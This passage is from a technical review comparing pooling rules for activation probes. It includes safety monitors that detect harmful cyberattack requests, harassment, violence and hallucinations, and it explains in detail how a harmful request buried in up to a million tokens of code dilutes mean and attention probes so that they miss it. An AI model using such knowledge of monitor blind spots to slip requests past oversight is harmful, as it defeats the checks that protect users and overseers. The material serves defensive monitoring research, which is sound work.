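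Summing activations instead of averaging them can affect results through the optimiser. Ennadir and colleagues trained every rule with Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights, for ten passes over the data at a step size of 0.001. Adam rescales its steps, so a weight moves by roughly 0.001 at a time however large its gradient is. If every text has 20 tokens, a classifier with weights W on the sum gives the same scores as one with weights 20W on the mean, so a step of 0.001 in W is equivalent to a step of 0.02 for the mean. If 0.001 suits the mean, 0.02 may be so large that the weights keep overshooting their best values. When lengths vary, summing also gives long texts larger gradients and therefore more influence on the direction of each step.

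This explanation is an inference, because the experiment used one step size for all rules. If it is right, results should vary more from run to run with the sum than with the mean, and they did in all twelve comparisons (six models, each on bank questions and tweets). For Llama3-8B on bank questions, the standard deviation over five runs was 1.1 points with the sum and 0.3 with the mean.

The larger effective step is also consistent with the sum's lead on several time-series datasets, which Ennadir and colleagues attribute to faster learning. On ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings, the mean scored 65.19% with a standard deviation of zero in all three sizes of the time-series model, while the sum scored between 76% and 83%. The mean's constant accuracy suggests that the classifier put every recording in the same class, as an undertrained one might. Dividing every sum by one fixed number,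 such as the average text length, would test the step-size explanation, because it removes the difference in overall size but keeps the dependence on each text's length.

### The last token against the mean

Results vary far more for the last token than for the sum. The last token unsurprisingly leads on next-token prediction, because the model's own output layer is a linear map that predicts the next token from the last activation, and the new layer only has to relearn that map. The mean blends this activation with earlier ones, which the model used to predict earlier tokens.

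On bank questions, last-token pooling scored 45.1% with Llama3-8B, 74.8% with the similarly sized Mistral-7B and 23.2% with Qwen 2.5. Mean pooling scored between 83% and 89% with all three. Ennadir and colleagues write that differences between rules shrink in larger models, but last-token pooling scored only about 34% in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, more than 50 points below mean pooling. Llama may store information about the question in a form that is harder to learn from than Mistral's in ten passes of training at a fixed step size, since its last activation is unlikely to hold so much less of that information.

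The comparison also depends on where the text stops. Ennadir and colleagues cut the passages in the endings task to different maximum lengths and repeated the test with Mistral-7B:

| Maximum length in tokens | Last token (F1) | Mean (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.454 | 0.503 |
| 32 | 0.621 | 0.702 |
| 64 | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| 128 | 0.781 | 0.771 |

Last-token pooling trails when the limit is short, presumably because many passages break off mid-sentence and the last token is then an arbitrary word with no special role. It is slightly ahead once most of the text fits.

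EleutherAI compared mean pooling with using the last token on two collections of datasets, taking activations from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. The mean usually did better on the first collection, which comes from a project called MOSAIC and includes news topics, product reviews, short biographies, computer code and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The last token usually did better on the second, which consists of the datasets with a single label per text from a study called *Neurons in a Haystack*. Models, layers and training were the same for both collections, so the reversal must come from the data, but EleutherAI doesn't identify which property of the data is responsible.

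Studies of safety monitoring also disagree. McKenzie and colleagues found that the last token did consistently poorly at detecting high-stakes requests, but Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that the last token did much better than a mean. Their study, done at OpenAI, used a version of GPT-4o and four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

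Several differences could account for this. Tillman and Mossing took an unusual mean, scaling each activation to length 1 before averaging, which discards the information in its size. They also used a layer about three quarters of the way up the model, whereas McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80. At a later layer, the model has had more chance to gather information at the last token. McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer using an early probe design and kept it for all six rules, so another layer might have worked better for the last token.

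The training data differ as well. McKenzie and colleagues trained on about 8,000 synthetic messages written by GPT-4o and tested on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, conversations with chatbots and requests that use software tools. In their main tests, Tillman and Mossing drew training and test examples from the same dataset. A last-token probe depends on how messages end, and endings may differ more between synthetic and real messages than average content does. Neither study tested these explanations.

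Adding text after the passage can change a probe's accuracy, especially for last-token probes. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* trained probes to detect environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from company reports and news. On the governance sentences, it compared seven wrappers, or fixed wordings placed around the sentence. One was the bare sentence, one added a short question, and five added a definition of governance and a question. The last-token probe was least accurate with the bare sentence in all three models tested. Its accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points across the wrappers, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 points for the mean-pooled probe.

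The wrapper around a sentence can change which pooling rule scores higher. In Gemma-4-31B, the last-token probe ranged from 83.0% to 87.8% and the mean-pooled probe from 85.4% to 87.0%, so the mean must have scored higher with the bare sentence and the last token with its best wrapper. With only 500 test sentences, each figure is uncertain by about three points. A question about governance encourages the model to gather the relevant information at the end, which a bare sentence doesn't do. Tillman and Mossing found the same benefit when they ended each passage with a question, such as whether it contained violence, and the benefit was largest when they had few labelled examples.

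### Learned weights

If the best fixed rule depends on the task, a probe could learn the rule from data. Ennadir and colleagues tested a simple version that learns one weight for each position in the text, regardless of which token is there. For Mistral-7B, the learned weights were nearly equal on the classification tasks, as in a mean, but fell mostly on the final position in next-token prediction. In Llama3-8B, this rule matched or beat the mean on all five tasks. But in their version of GPT-2, a much smaller model, it scored 74.0% on bank questions, compared with 86.5% for the mean, even though equal weights would have reproduced the mean.

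The benchmarks disagree on how useful attention probes are. McKenzie and colleagues ranked the attention probe first overall, with an average AUROC of 0.916 over the six test datasets. Attention probes on two smaller models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.913 and 0.887. But the attention probe's lead over the mean and softmax rules was small, and softmax scored slightly higher on the test datasets. The softmax rule used a temperature of 5, so a token that scores 2 points higher than another gets only about 1.5 times the weight. Unless scores vary widely, this weighting is close to a plain mean, so the two rules should give similar results.

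EleutherAI tested a version with several heads, each with its own token weights and scoring direction. On the MOSAIC datasets, one head gave mixed results against mean pooling, and eight heads mostly beat it. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. The gain may come from reading several groups of tokens separately, but an eight-head probe for a yes-or-no label also has about 16 times as many weights as a mean-pooled probe. EleutherAI didn't compare it with a mean-pooled classifier of the same size, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the gain comes from better pooling or from the extra weights.

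On the *Neurons in a Haystack* datasets, an attention probe with even a single head did better than a mean-pooled probe. With eight heads, it was not clearly better than a last-token probe, and results were noisy. A last-token probe is a special case of this attention probe, so a perfectly trained attention probe would fit its training data at least as well. It sometimes did worse on test data, which must be due to incomplete training or to overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training examples).

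The choice of optimiser can change a probe's results even when the pooling rule stays the same. EleutherAI trained the mean-pooled probe with both AdamW, a variant of Adam, and LBFGS, which also estimates how the slope of the error changes, and LBFGS gave better results. A linear probe with a fixed penalty on its weights has a single best solution, so both optimisers would reach it if they ran long enough on the same problem. AdamW probably stopped before reaching it. The eight-head probe always beat the mean-pooled probe trained with AdamW, but beat the one trained with LBFGS only most of the time, so a benchmark that used AdamW throughout would have overstated the benefit of attention.

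This may partly explain why McKenzie and colleagues, who used AdamW for all their probes, found a single attention head more useful than EleutherAI did. It can't fully explain the difference, because EleutherAI's single head gave mixed results even against the mean probe trained with AdamW. The two groups also used different models, labels and training settings.

McKenzie and colleagues found that the attention and softmax rules needed about 100 training examples to outperform the mean. In the tests by Ennadir and colleagues, attention pooling scored 87.0% on bank questions in GPT-2 but averaged only 51.1% in Llama3-8B, with a standard deviation of 34 points over five runs. Some of those runs must have succeeded while others failed badly, which shows how fragile training can be. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well attention pooling performs when training works.

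Another alternative to a plain average is to transform each activation before averaging, as the function φ does in the theorems on sets. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) replaced the activation of each token in a model's reply with its angles to the activations of 600 fixed example texts. They averaged the angles over the reply and trained a linear probe to predict whether a separate safety model would label the reply unsafe. The AUROC was 0.949 on one dataset and 0.875 on another, below the 0.965 and 0.886 for a probe on the plain mean.

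This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the angles use activations from all layers and the plain mean uses one. The angles also had a different purpose, which was to let a probe trained on one model work on another. Still, the result shows that a summary can in principle keep more information than the average without predicting better.

### Maxima over raw activations and over learned features

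McKenzie and colleagues found that the maximum of token scores and the maximum of rolling means did worse than the mean on most datasets. Both came close to the mean on MTS, a set of conversations between doctors and patients. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may determine whether a text in MTS counts as high-stakes, which would fit the algebra. But the MTS test set has only 86 conversations, half of them high-stakes. An AUROC near 0.9 on a set this small has a standard error of about 0.03, so the ranking of the rules on MTS is uncertain.

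Tillman and Mossing instead took the maximum of each column before training a probe. On raw activations, this did worse than using the last token. It worked much better on the feature values from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their dictionary had about 512,000 features, with about 64 active per token. They took each feature's highest value in the text, kept the 1,000 features whose values differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on them. With enough labelled examples, this beat a probe on the raw last-token activation at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers.

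The difference arises because the maximum of each column depends on the choice of axes, whereas the mean doesn't. In the toy text used earlier, the activations are (1, 1), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the column maxima are (3, 2). If we instead describe each activation (a, b) by a + b and a − b, the four tokens become (2, 0), (2, −2), (3, 3) and (1, −1), with column maxima of (3, 3). Converting back gives a = 3 and b = 0, so the maximum is now (3, 0). The mean is (1, 1) whichever axes we use for the calculation.

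A single entry in a raw activation usually has no clear meaning, so neither does its maximum over a text. A sparse autoencoder feature is more likely to correspond to something recognisable, such as a threat. When it does, its maximum measures how strongly that thing appears at its clearest point, and the rest of the text cannot dilute it.

Sparsity seems to matter less. The autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries for each feature, then sets the weak sums to zero. When Tillman and Mossing skipped the second step and took each feature's maximum weighted sum, performance was about the same. Without that step, the method is score pooling along 1,000 directions, followed by a linear classifier that combines the maxima. An ordinary max probe learns its one direction from the labelled examples, whereas the autoencoder learned these directions from billions of tokens of unlabelled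 text.

On film reviews, however, the pooled features did worse than last-token probes when there were few labelled examples, and taking the features at the last token alone improved the results. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the activations at the end of a review already contain most of the information about sentiment, so the other tokens mainly add noise. They also tested how well probes for harassment and for violence transferred from English to other languages and from single messages to conversations. In two of these four tests, probes on pooled features did worse on the new data than raw last-token probes that had done equally well on familiar data.

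The study of company reports conflicts with the finding that maxima over raw activations do badly. It compared the last token, the mean and the maximum of each column for four models and three topics, and chose the rule with the best accuracy on 500 validation sentences for each combination of model and topic. The maximum was best in six of the twelve combinations, the mean in one, and the last token in five, including all four with environmental sentences.

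Part of the explanation may be that the study classified single sentences, whereas the texts for harassment and violence were often hundreds of tokens long. A column's maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens even when the text contains nothing relevant, which adds more noise when lengths differ widely. The count also makes the mean look worse than it was, because the study broke ties in favour of the last token, then the maximum, then the mean. For the best probes, the 95% intervals over all 2,000 sentences extend about 1 to 1.5 points either side, so small differences between rules could be due to chance.

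### Detecting a concept and measuring how much there is

The mean was the best rule in only one of those twelve combinations, but it was the best for measuring how much of a paragraph was about one of the same topics. The researchers built ten-sentence paragraphs with k sentences about the topic and checked whether a probe's score rose with k. They had trained the probes on single sentences with yes-or-no labels, so the training data contained no examples of degree.

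Across the twelve combinations of model and topic, the rank correlation between score and k was 0.82 to 0.93 for the mean-pooled probe and 0.61 to 0.89 for the probes with the highest validation accuracy. Excluding paragraphs in which none or all of the sentences were on topic lowered the ranges to 0.76 to 0.91 for the mean-pooled probe and 0.50 to 0.83 for the probes with the highest validation accuracy.

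The pooling rule with the best validation accuracy on single sentences was good at detecting the topic but usually not the best at measuring how much of a text was about it. The algebra suggests why. If every sentence on the topic raises its tokens' scores by about the same amount, a paragraph's mean score rises in proportion to the share of such sentences. The maximum is already high after the first relevant sentence, so a second adds little. The last token's activation can reflect earlier sentences, but the model need not keep a count of them there.

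## Experiments in which few tokens of a long text carry the signal

Many of the texts in those benchmarks were a sentence or a few hundred tokens long, so a single relevant phrase still contributed substantially to the average. Safety monitors also have to handle much longer inputs, such as a prompt with several code repositories and one harmful request that makes up a tiny fraction of the tokens. The algebra predicts that an average will miss such a request, and that a maximum will catch it but raise more false alarms as texts get longer.

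### A harmful request in a million tokens of code

Kramár and colleagues tested probes under these conditions on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on middle-layer activations from 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short requests for help with cyberattacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that turn harmful over several messages.

They then tested the probes on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They built harmless prompts by taking an ordinary coding request, having Gemini recall public code repositories on related subjects, and putting the code before or after the request. They built attacks by putting a harmful request at the start of the prompt, at the end, or just before the last repository. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the harmful request matched one in the training data.

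Each probe raises an alarm when its score exceeds a cut-off. Kramár and colleagues set the cut-offs on short prompts, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe and its cut-off both carry over from short texts to long ones.

They compared these rules:

- **Mean.** A linear probe scores every token, and the output is the average score.
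- **Moving average.** This is the rule mentioned earlier, which trains with the mean and outputs the highest value of a moving average. Each new token gets half the weight, so token scores of 0, 8, 0 and 0 give averages of 0, 4, 2 and 1, and the output is 4. Three scores of 8 in a row would bring it to 7.
- **Attention.** A small neural network first transforms each activation. Several heads (ten by default) then each take an attention-weighted average of the tokens' scores, called values, over the whole prompt. The output is the sum over the heads.
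- **MultiMax.** Each head ignores the weights and takes the highest value in the prompt. The output is again the sum over the heads.
- **Rolling attention.** A window of ten tokens slides along the prompt. In each position, the probe takes the attention-weighted average of the values inside the window, and the output is the highest of these averages.

All figures in the table are percentages. Except in the last row, the probes trained without any long prompts.

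| Rule | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.37 | 1.73 | 1.01 | 13.55 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Trained with attention, tested with MultiMax | 8.35 | 0.0 | 1.88 | 43.97 |
| MultiMax in training and testing | 15.31 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.76 |
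| Rolling attention | 8.58 | 3.03 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
| Trained with rolling attention, tested with MultiMax | 8.12 | 1.73 | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 1.17 |

On short prompts, every rule missed between 8% and 16% of attacks. On long prompts, the range runs from none to nearly all.

The small differences in the third column mean little. Apart from the last row, every miss rate on long prompts is a multiple of 1/231, so the test set probably held 231 attacks. If so, 1.73% is four missed attacks and 3.03% is seven.

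### How the request gets lost

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and every token of code scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, half of them code, the mean is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, where all the rest is code, the request raises the mean from −1 to −0.9988. Each token of the request would have to score about 9,000 to bring the mean above zero.

When the request comes before the code, causal masking prevents the code from changing the request's activations. The request's tokens therefore score exactly as they would in a short prompt, and the probe misses the request only because those tokens are combined with everything that follows.

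Poor training can explain little of the rise in the mean probe's miss rate to 99.13%, because a poorly trained probe should do badly on short prompts too, and this one missed only 13.69% of short attacks. The probe may still have been poorly trained. On a set of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe reached a median AUROC of only 0.81, while logistic regression in an earlier study had reached 0.94. They suspect the cause was their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes.

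The attention probe's failure is more surprising, because the probe can in principle give the request nearly all the weight. But the weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so the request's share shrinks as the code gets longer. If a request token's raw weight is e⁶ (about 400) times that of a code token, the request gets 98% of the weight in a prompt with 100 request tokens and 900 code tokens. With the same 100 request tokens in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it gets 4%. If the values are 10 for the request and −1 for the code, the head's output falls from about 9.8 to −0.5.

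For the request to get half the weight in the long prompt, the ratio would have to be about 9,000, or e⁹·¹. Training on short prompts does little to push the ratio that high, because raising the request's weight from 98% to 99.9% hardly changes the output. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Barnfield and colleagues that softmax attention finds very sparse signals, because the theorem assumes the best possible weights for the given length.

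The attention probe tested by Kramár and colleagues missed 87.88% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on the long harmless prompts. These results contradict a passage in their paper that describes the probe's problem on long texts as overtriggering, meaning too many false alarms.

Dilution also occurs in the attention blocks of language models. *LongGuard* (2026) studied six guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe. It placed a short unsafe passage in harmless filler and measured the share of attention that went to the passage from the position that produces the verdict. As the text grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, this share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. In a control that repeated the unsafe passage instead of adding filler, the share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone did not cause the drop.

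If the passage stayed the same length, its share of the tokens fell about 128-fold, so the guard models' attention offset most, but not all, of the dilution. This matters for last-token probes because an early passage can affect the final activation only through attention.

### What a maximum costs

The moving average missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but its false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% on short prompts to 13.55% on long ones. It gives each new token half the weight, which reduces noise only as much as averaging three tokens would if token scores vary independently. The output is then close to a plain maximum, which grows with the number of tokens.

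If token scores follow a standard normal distribution, the highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.2 on average, and the highest of 900,000 is about 4.8. With a cut-off of 4, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 3% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens practically always.

If each stretch of 1,000 tokens had an independent 1% chance of crossing the cut-off, a prompt with 900 such stretches would cross it 99.99% of the time. The observed rate for real code was 13.55%, which corresponds to a chance of about one in 6,000 per stretch. Presumably most code contains nothing that resembles an attack, and the few high scores cluster in the same prompts.

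Taking a maximum causes false alarms on shorter texts too. On harmless conversations about cybersecurity, which were much shorter, the moving average raised a false alarm 75.41% of the time and the mean 8.20%. One suspicious phrase is enough to trigger a maximum, even if the rest of the conversation shows that it is harmless. But the moving average missed only 5.41% of the conversations that did turn harmful, compared with 63.32% for the mean.

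MultiMax raises fewer false alarms when the probe is also trained with it. Switching a probe trained with attention to MultiMax at test time removed every miss on long prompts but raised the false alarm rate from 0.0% to 43.97%. This is likely because a token with a high value but a very small weight barely affects the output during attention training, so training leaves the value high. MultiMax discards the weights and picks up these high values. A probe trained with MultiMax from the start had a false alarm rate of only 7.76%, probably because training had lowered the highest values in harmless texts.

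Adding heads made false alarms more common. A 20-head probe that used MultiMax in both training and testing flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts. Each head adds its own maximum to the sum, so an unusual token can raise the total through any of them.

### Ten-token windows

Rolling attention mostly avoids both problems. Each token shares attention weight with the nine others in its window instead of with 900,000. In the example above, some windows lie entirely inside the 100-token request, so the highest window average is at least 10 however much code surrounds the request. An isolated high value also affects the score less than under MultiMax, unless its token gets most of the weight in its window.

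McKenzie and colleagues found that plain rolling means did worse than the mean on most of their datasets, but their texts were far shorter and their windows four times as long. In the Gemini experiment, rolling attention missed 3.03% of long attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.23%. A probe trained with rolling attention also worked well when MultiMax was used at test time, missing 1.73% with a false-alarm rate of 1.85%. This again suggests that training matters as much as the rule applied at test time.

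An automated search reached a similar solution. Kramár and colleagues started with an attention probe and modified it using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design it found keeps the highest and lowest values of each learned feature across the prompt. This design missed 4.76% of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.72%. However, the search was partly optimizing for long prompts, because its score included errors on some of them.

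### The same rule with other training data

Much of the attention probe's failure on long attacks came from training only on short prompts, as the last row of the table shows. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data and kept the same rule, the probe missed 1.34% of long attacks instead of 87.88%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.17%. In the earlier example, training on long prompts would favor raising the weight ratio from 400 to well above 9,000.

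Training on long prompts increased the training cost 22-fold. In a model with 8,192 entries per activation and two bytes per entry, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up about 15 gigabytes. The activations for a few thousand such prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the data has to be moved in and out throughout training. Rolling attention gets similar results from training on short prompts, so its main benefit is the lower cost.

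Rolling attention is also unnecessary when training and test texts match in length. On public datasets where both came from the same source, ordinary attention outperformed it by less than 0.01 in median AUROC.

Kramár and colleagues don't report results for a mean-pooled probe trained on long prompts. Such a probe would probably improve less, because a mean gives every token the same weight regardless of the training data.

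Because the cut-offs were fixed, it is unclear how much of each failure comes from poor ranking and how much from a cut-off that suits only short texts. A higher cut-off for long prompts would reduce the moving average's false alarms, and a lower one might let the attention probe, which had no false alarms, catch more attacks. AUROC on the long prompts would show how much each cause contributes.

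### Mean and maximum over the same features

The Gemini experiment changes more than the pooling rule, since the mean probe is linear and the attention probes contain a small network. Fujikawa and Sato (2026) isolated the pooling rule better in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, though on much shorter texts. Their task was to detect whether a model's answer contains a hallucination (a made-up or false statement). They converted each token's activation into 256 learned features, took either the mean or the maximum of each feature over the answer, and applied a linear classifier to the result.

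On LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, they tested three models at limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. The maximum had the higher AUROC in all six cases:

| Model | Average answer length at each limit | Lead of the maximum at each limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 188 and 391 tokens | 0.013 and 0.010 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 237 and 922 tokens | 0.081 and 0.121 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 241 and 983 tokens | 0.028 and 0.046 |

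The lead grew for the two models whose answers became about four times as long and shrank slightly for the one whose answers only doubled. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the prompts and the share of hallucinated answers also changed with the token limit. At 1,024 tokens, the training data contained only 69 hallucinated answers for the 12B model and 35 for the 70B model, so Fujikawa and Sato don't attribute the change to length alone.

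They also give a theoretical reason for the maximum's advantage. Suppose only s of an answer's T tokens activate a feature and the rest contribute exactly zero. The squared length of the gradient, which controls the size of a training step, is then larger with the maximum by a factor of order (T/s)². With 5 relevant tokens out of 500, that factor is about 10,000. The effect is probably much smaller in their experiments, because they trained with Adam, which rescales its steps.

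The maximum's advantage depended on learning features before pooling. On four sets of short questions, the maximum over learned features did better than the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of each raw activation entry before applying the network, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve. This fits the earlier point that a maximum over raw entries depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

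### Short sounds in a recording

A similar problem arises in audio, where a bird call or a car horn may last a fraction of a second in a ten-second clip. Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues studied it in *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025; ICLR 2026), using six audio models that divide a recording into patches, each covering a short time and a narrow band of frequencies. A ten-second clip gives 64 × 8 = 512 patches with one activation each, plus a global token that the model can use to summarise the clip.

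The usual linear probe uses only the global token. The alternative compares every patch with a set of learned patterns called prototypes, keeps each prototype's highest match score in the clip, and feeds these scores into a linear classifier. A short sound then needs to match a prototype in only one patch.

Rauch and colleagues measured performance by mean average precision, which reaches 100 when, for each type of sound, every clip that contains it ranks above every clip that doesn't. Across five datasets of overlapping sounds, prototypes scored an average of 14.41 points higher than the global token. With the EAT model on AudioSet-20k, a collection of labelled clips, the global token scored 17.29, attention over the patches 26.11 and prototypes 31.67. Retraining the whole model gives 40.2, so prototypes closed 63% of the gap between the global token and full retraining without changing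 the model.

The global token clearly omits information that the patches contain, but short sounds only partly explain this. On ESC-50, where each clip has a single label, EAT's global token reached 75.3% accuracy, prototypes 86.8% and attention 89.8%. The global token was therefore a poor summary even without competing sounds, and attention, which uses a single weighted average, did better than the prototypes. Prototypes led consistently only when clips contained several sounds.

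The number of prototypes also affects the score. On a dataset of city sounds, EAT's global token scored 77.76. Using one prototype per type of sound raised this only to 80.05, and reaching 89 took many more prototypes. Much of the gain there seems to come from having many patterns to match, not just from taking the maximum.

The failure also depended on training, as it did with the attention probe for Gemini. After EAT was trained further on labelled AudioSet clips, its global token scored 44.32 on AudioSet-20k and prototypes scored 44.64. For another model, SSLAM, the global token scored higher, at 45.72 against 43.70. One vector can evidently hold information about brief sounds if training rewards it. But prototypes still scored higher on bird recordings, which this extra training did not target.

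The study provides less evidence about averaging, because its baseline was the global token rather than the mean of the patches. The closest equivalent to that baseline in a language model is a last-token probe.

### Labels on the invented words themselves

All the probes so far were trained with one label per text or clip, so training had to identify which tokens mattered. Labelling individual tokens removes that step. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for every name, date, citation and similar detail in a model's long answers and marked the ones it could not confirm. The marked spans are short, with a median of five tokens in one model's answers.

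The probe's training loss has two parts. The first treats each token as a separate example with its span's label, and counts tokens outside any span as negative. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each span. Training starts with the first part alone and gradually shifts to the second. Under the second part, the probe has to give a high score to only one token of an invented detail, but it still has to give a low score to every token of a correct one.

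On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe trained this way reached an AUROC of 0.87 at separating invented details from real ones. A version of semantic entropy, which asks the model repeatedly and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies, reached 0.71. The maximum can grow only slightly with answer length because it is taken over a span of a few tokens instead of the whole answer.

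When the probe's flags on individual details are used to judge an entire answer, the chance of a false flag grows with the number of details. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of real details, the probe caught 65% of invented ones. An answer with 20 real details would then have two false flags on average and, if the errors were independent, an 88% chance of at least one.

The length of the training texts also mattered here. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on short trivia answers stayed about 0.10 behind in AUROC on long answers, no matter how many examples they were trained on. Probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind on short ones. Both sets of probes combined token scores by the same rule, so the gap comes from the training data.

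The labels are imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 729 of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Some errors also don't belong to any single token. In a claim that a scientist joined an academy in a certain year, the person, the academy and the year may all exist while the connection between them is false. The labelling process then tends to mark the whole phrase.

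## Experiments in which averaging reveals meaning spread over many tokens

Averaging fails when a signal sits in a few tokens of a long text, but it should help when many tokens each carry a weak version of the same signal. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found the most direct evidence of this in language models in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. Without training a probe, they checked whether a language model's activations group captions the way an image model groups the matching pictures. Averaging the activations over the generated tokens gave a much closer match than using any single token.

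### Kernel alignment

Kernel alignment measures whether two systems represent the same examples as similar. Suppose three captioned photographs show a dog on a beach, a dog in snow and a closed power station. If the language model gives the two dog captions similar vectors and the image model does the same for the two dog photographs, alignment is high. The two systems can use vectors of different sizes because the method compares vectors only within each system.

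Let uᵢ be the language model's vector for example i, and vᵢ the image model's vector. Each system gives a table of similarities, called a kernel, with the entries

Kᵢⱼ = uᵢ·uⱼ and Lᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ.

Wang and colleagues clip extreme values and scale every vector to length 1 before computing these. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) then subtracts the row and column averages from each table, multiplies the matching entries, sums the products and divides by the overall magnitude of the two tables. The result is much like a correlation, with 1 meaning the tables agree perfectly and values close to 0 meaning they are unrelated.

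However, the standard formula can give a high similarity score to systems that share nothing. In random vectors with very many entries, each example resembles only itself, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. The two tables therefore look alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that raw similarity scores can have this kind of bias when examples are few and vectors are large. Wang and colleagues therefore used a debiased version, which leaves out the diagonal.

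### The mean over 128 generated tokens

The main experiment used 1,024 captions of Wikipedia images. For each one, Qwen3-14B received the instruction "Imagine what it would look like to see:" and the caption, but not the image, and generated 128 tokens. Wang and colleagues combined the last layer's activations at those tokens in several ways. The reference vectors came from DINOv2, an image model that processed the images.

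| Summary of the generated tokens | Alignment (debiased CKA) | Shared nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| Maximum of each column | 0.351 | 0.124 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.293 | 0.098 |
| Best single position | 0.291 | 0.091 |

The last column shows a cruder measure, the share of an example's nearest neighbours that the two systems have in common. The rules rank in the same order on this measure.

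The single position in the table did far worse than the mean, even though Wang and colleagues picked it for having the highest alignment. They didn't test the sum, but it would give exactly the same results as the mean, because every generation has 128 tokens. The attention result is little evidence about attention probes, since this experiment had no labels to learn the weights from.

For a given caption, Wang and colleagues also ranked the other captions by similarity and recorded the rank of the first one whose picture was among the ten most similar to the given caption's picture. The median rank was 7 with the mean over generated tokens and 39 with the last generated token, while random ranking would give about 68. The last token probably did so badly because generation stopped after 128 tokens even if the text was unfinished, as in one printed example that ends with the word "Now".

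Alignment also rose as the text went on and became more specific. Qwen3-14B usually began with a generic opening, repeated the request, recalled facts about the subject and only then described the scene. When Wang and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning mode and inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of the answer, alignment rose sharply at those words, although they contain nothing about the scene. A token's activation can evidently hold information about the caption that the word does not express.

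### Less noise or more information

To find out which parts of a generation carry the meaning, Wang and colleagues averaged the first, middle and last thirds separately and then mixed the three vectors:

h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃,

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. They tried 210 sets of weights. Mixtures of all three thirds aligned better than any one third, and the same happened when they divided each third into smaller pieces.

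The pattern also appeared for mathematics and science questions, with reference vectors taken from correct solutions, and for protein names, with reference vectors taken from a model of protein structure. Averaging over layers, however, did no better than the best single layer.

Averaging can itself change an alignment score, so Wang and colleagues tested for this effect by adding random noise to the averaged vectors. The noisy vectors aligned less well than the original averages when captions were paired with the correct pictures, but not when the pairs were shuffled so that each caption had the wrong picture. However, adding noise raised the score under the standard formula because of the bias described above.

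These tests show that averaging does not create agreement where there is none. The mixing experiment doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that different tokens hold complementary information. If all three thirds held the same information with independent noise, mixing them would reduce the noise, and the best mixture would still lie in the middle. The shuffling test can't rule this out, because with the wrong pictures there is no shared meaning for averaging to reveal.

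Mixing three generations from the same prompt with different random seeds improved alignment, which fits either explanation. Mixing three generations that described different regions of one picture improved it the most. This is better evidence that averaging can combine different pieces of information, but those pieces came from three different captions. Training probes for separate details of a caption on each third of a single generation would be a more direct test.

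### Where averaging did not help

Averaging over prompt tokens gave no such gain. Their mean reached an alignment of 0.184, compared with 0.410 for generated tokens, and only matched the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. Causal masking may explain this, since early tokens can't reflect the rest of the caption and so dilute the later ones in the average.

The gap between 0.184 and 0.410 partly reflects the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues used the last layer by default, but found that prompt tokens align best at intermediate layers. Generation also adds content. For the caption "Poolbeg generating station after being closed down", Qwen3-14B wrote that Poolbeg is a power station in Dublin, probably gas-fired. The longer text contains more words related to the picture, and a separate control is needed to test whether the gain comes from more than this added vocabulary.

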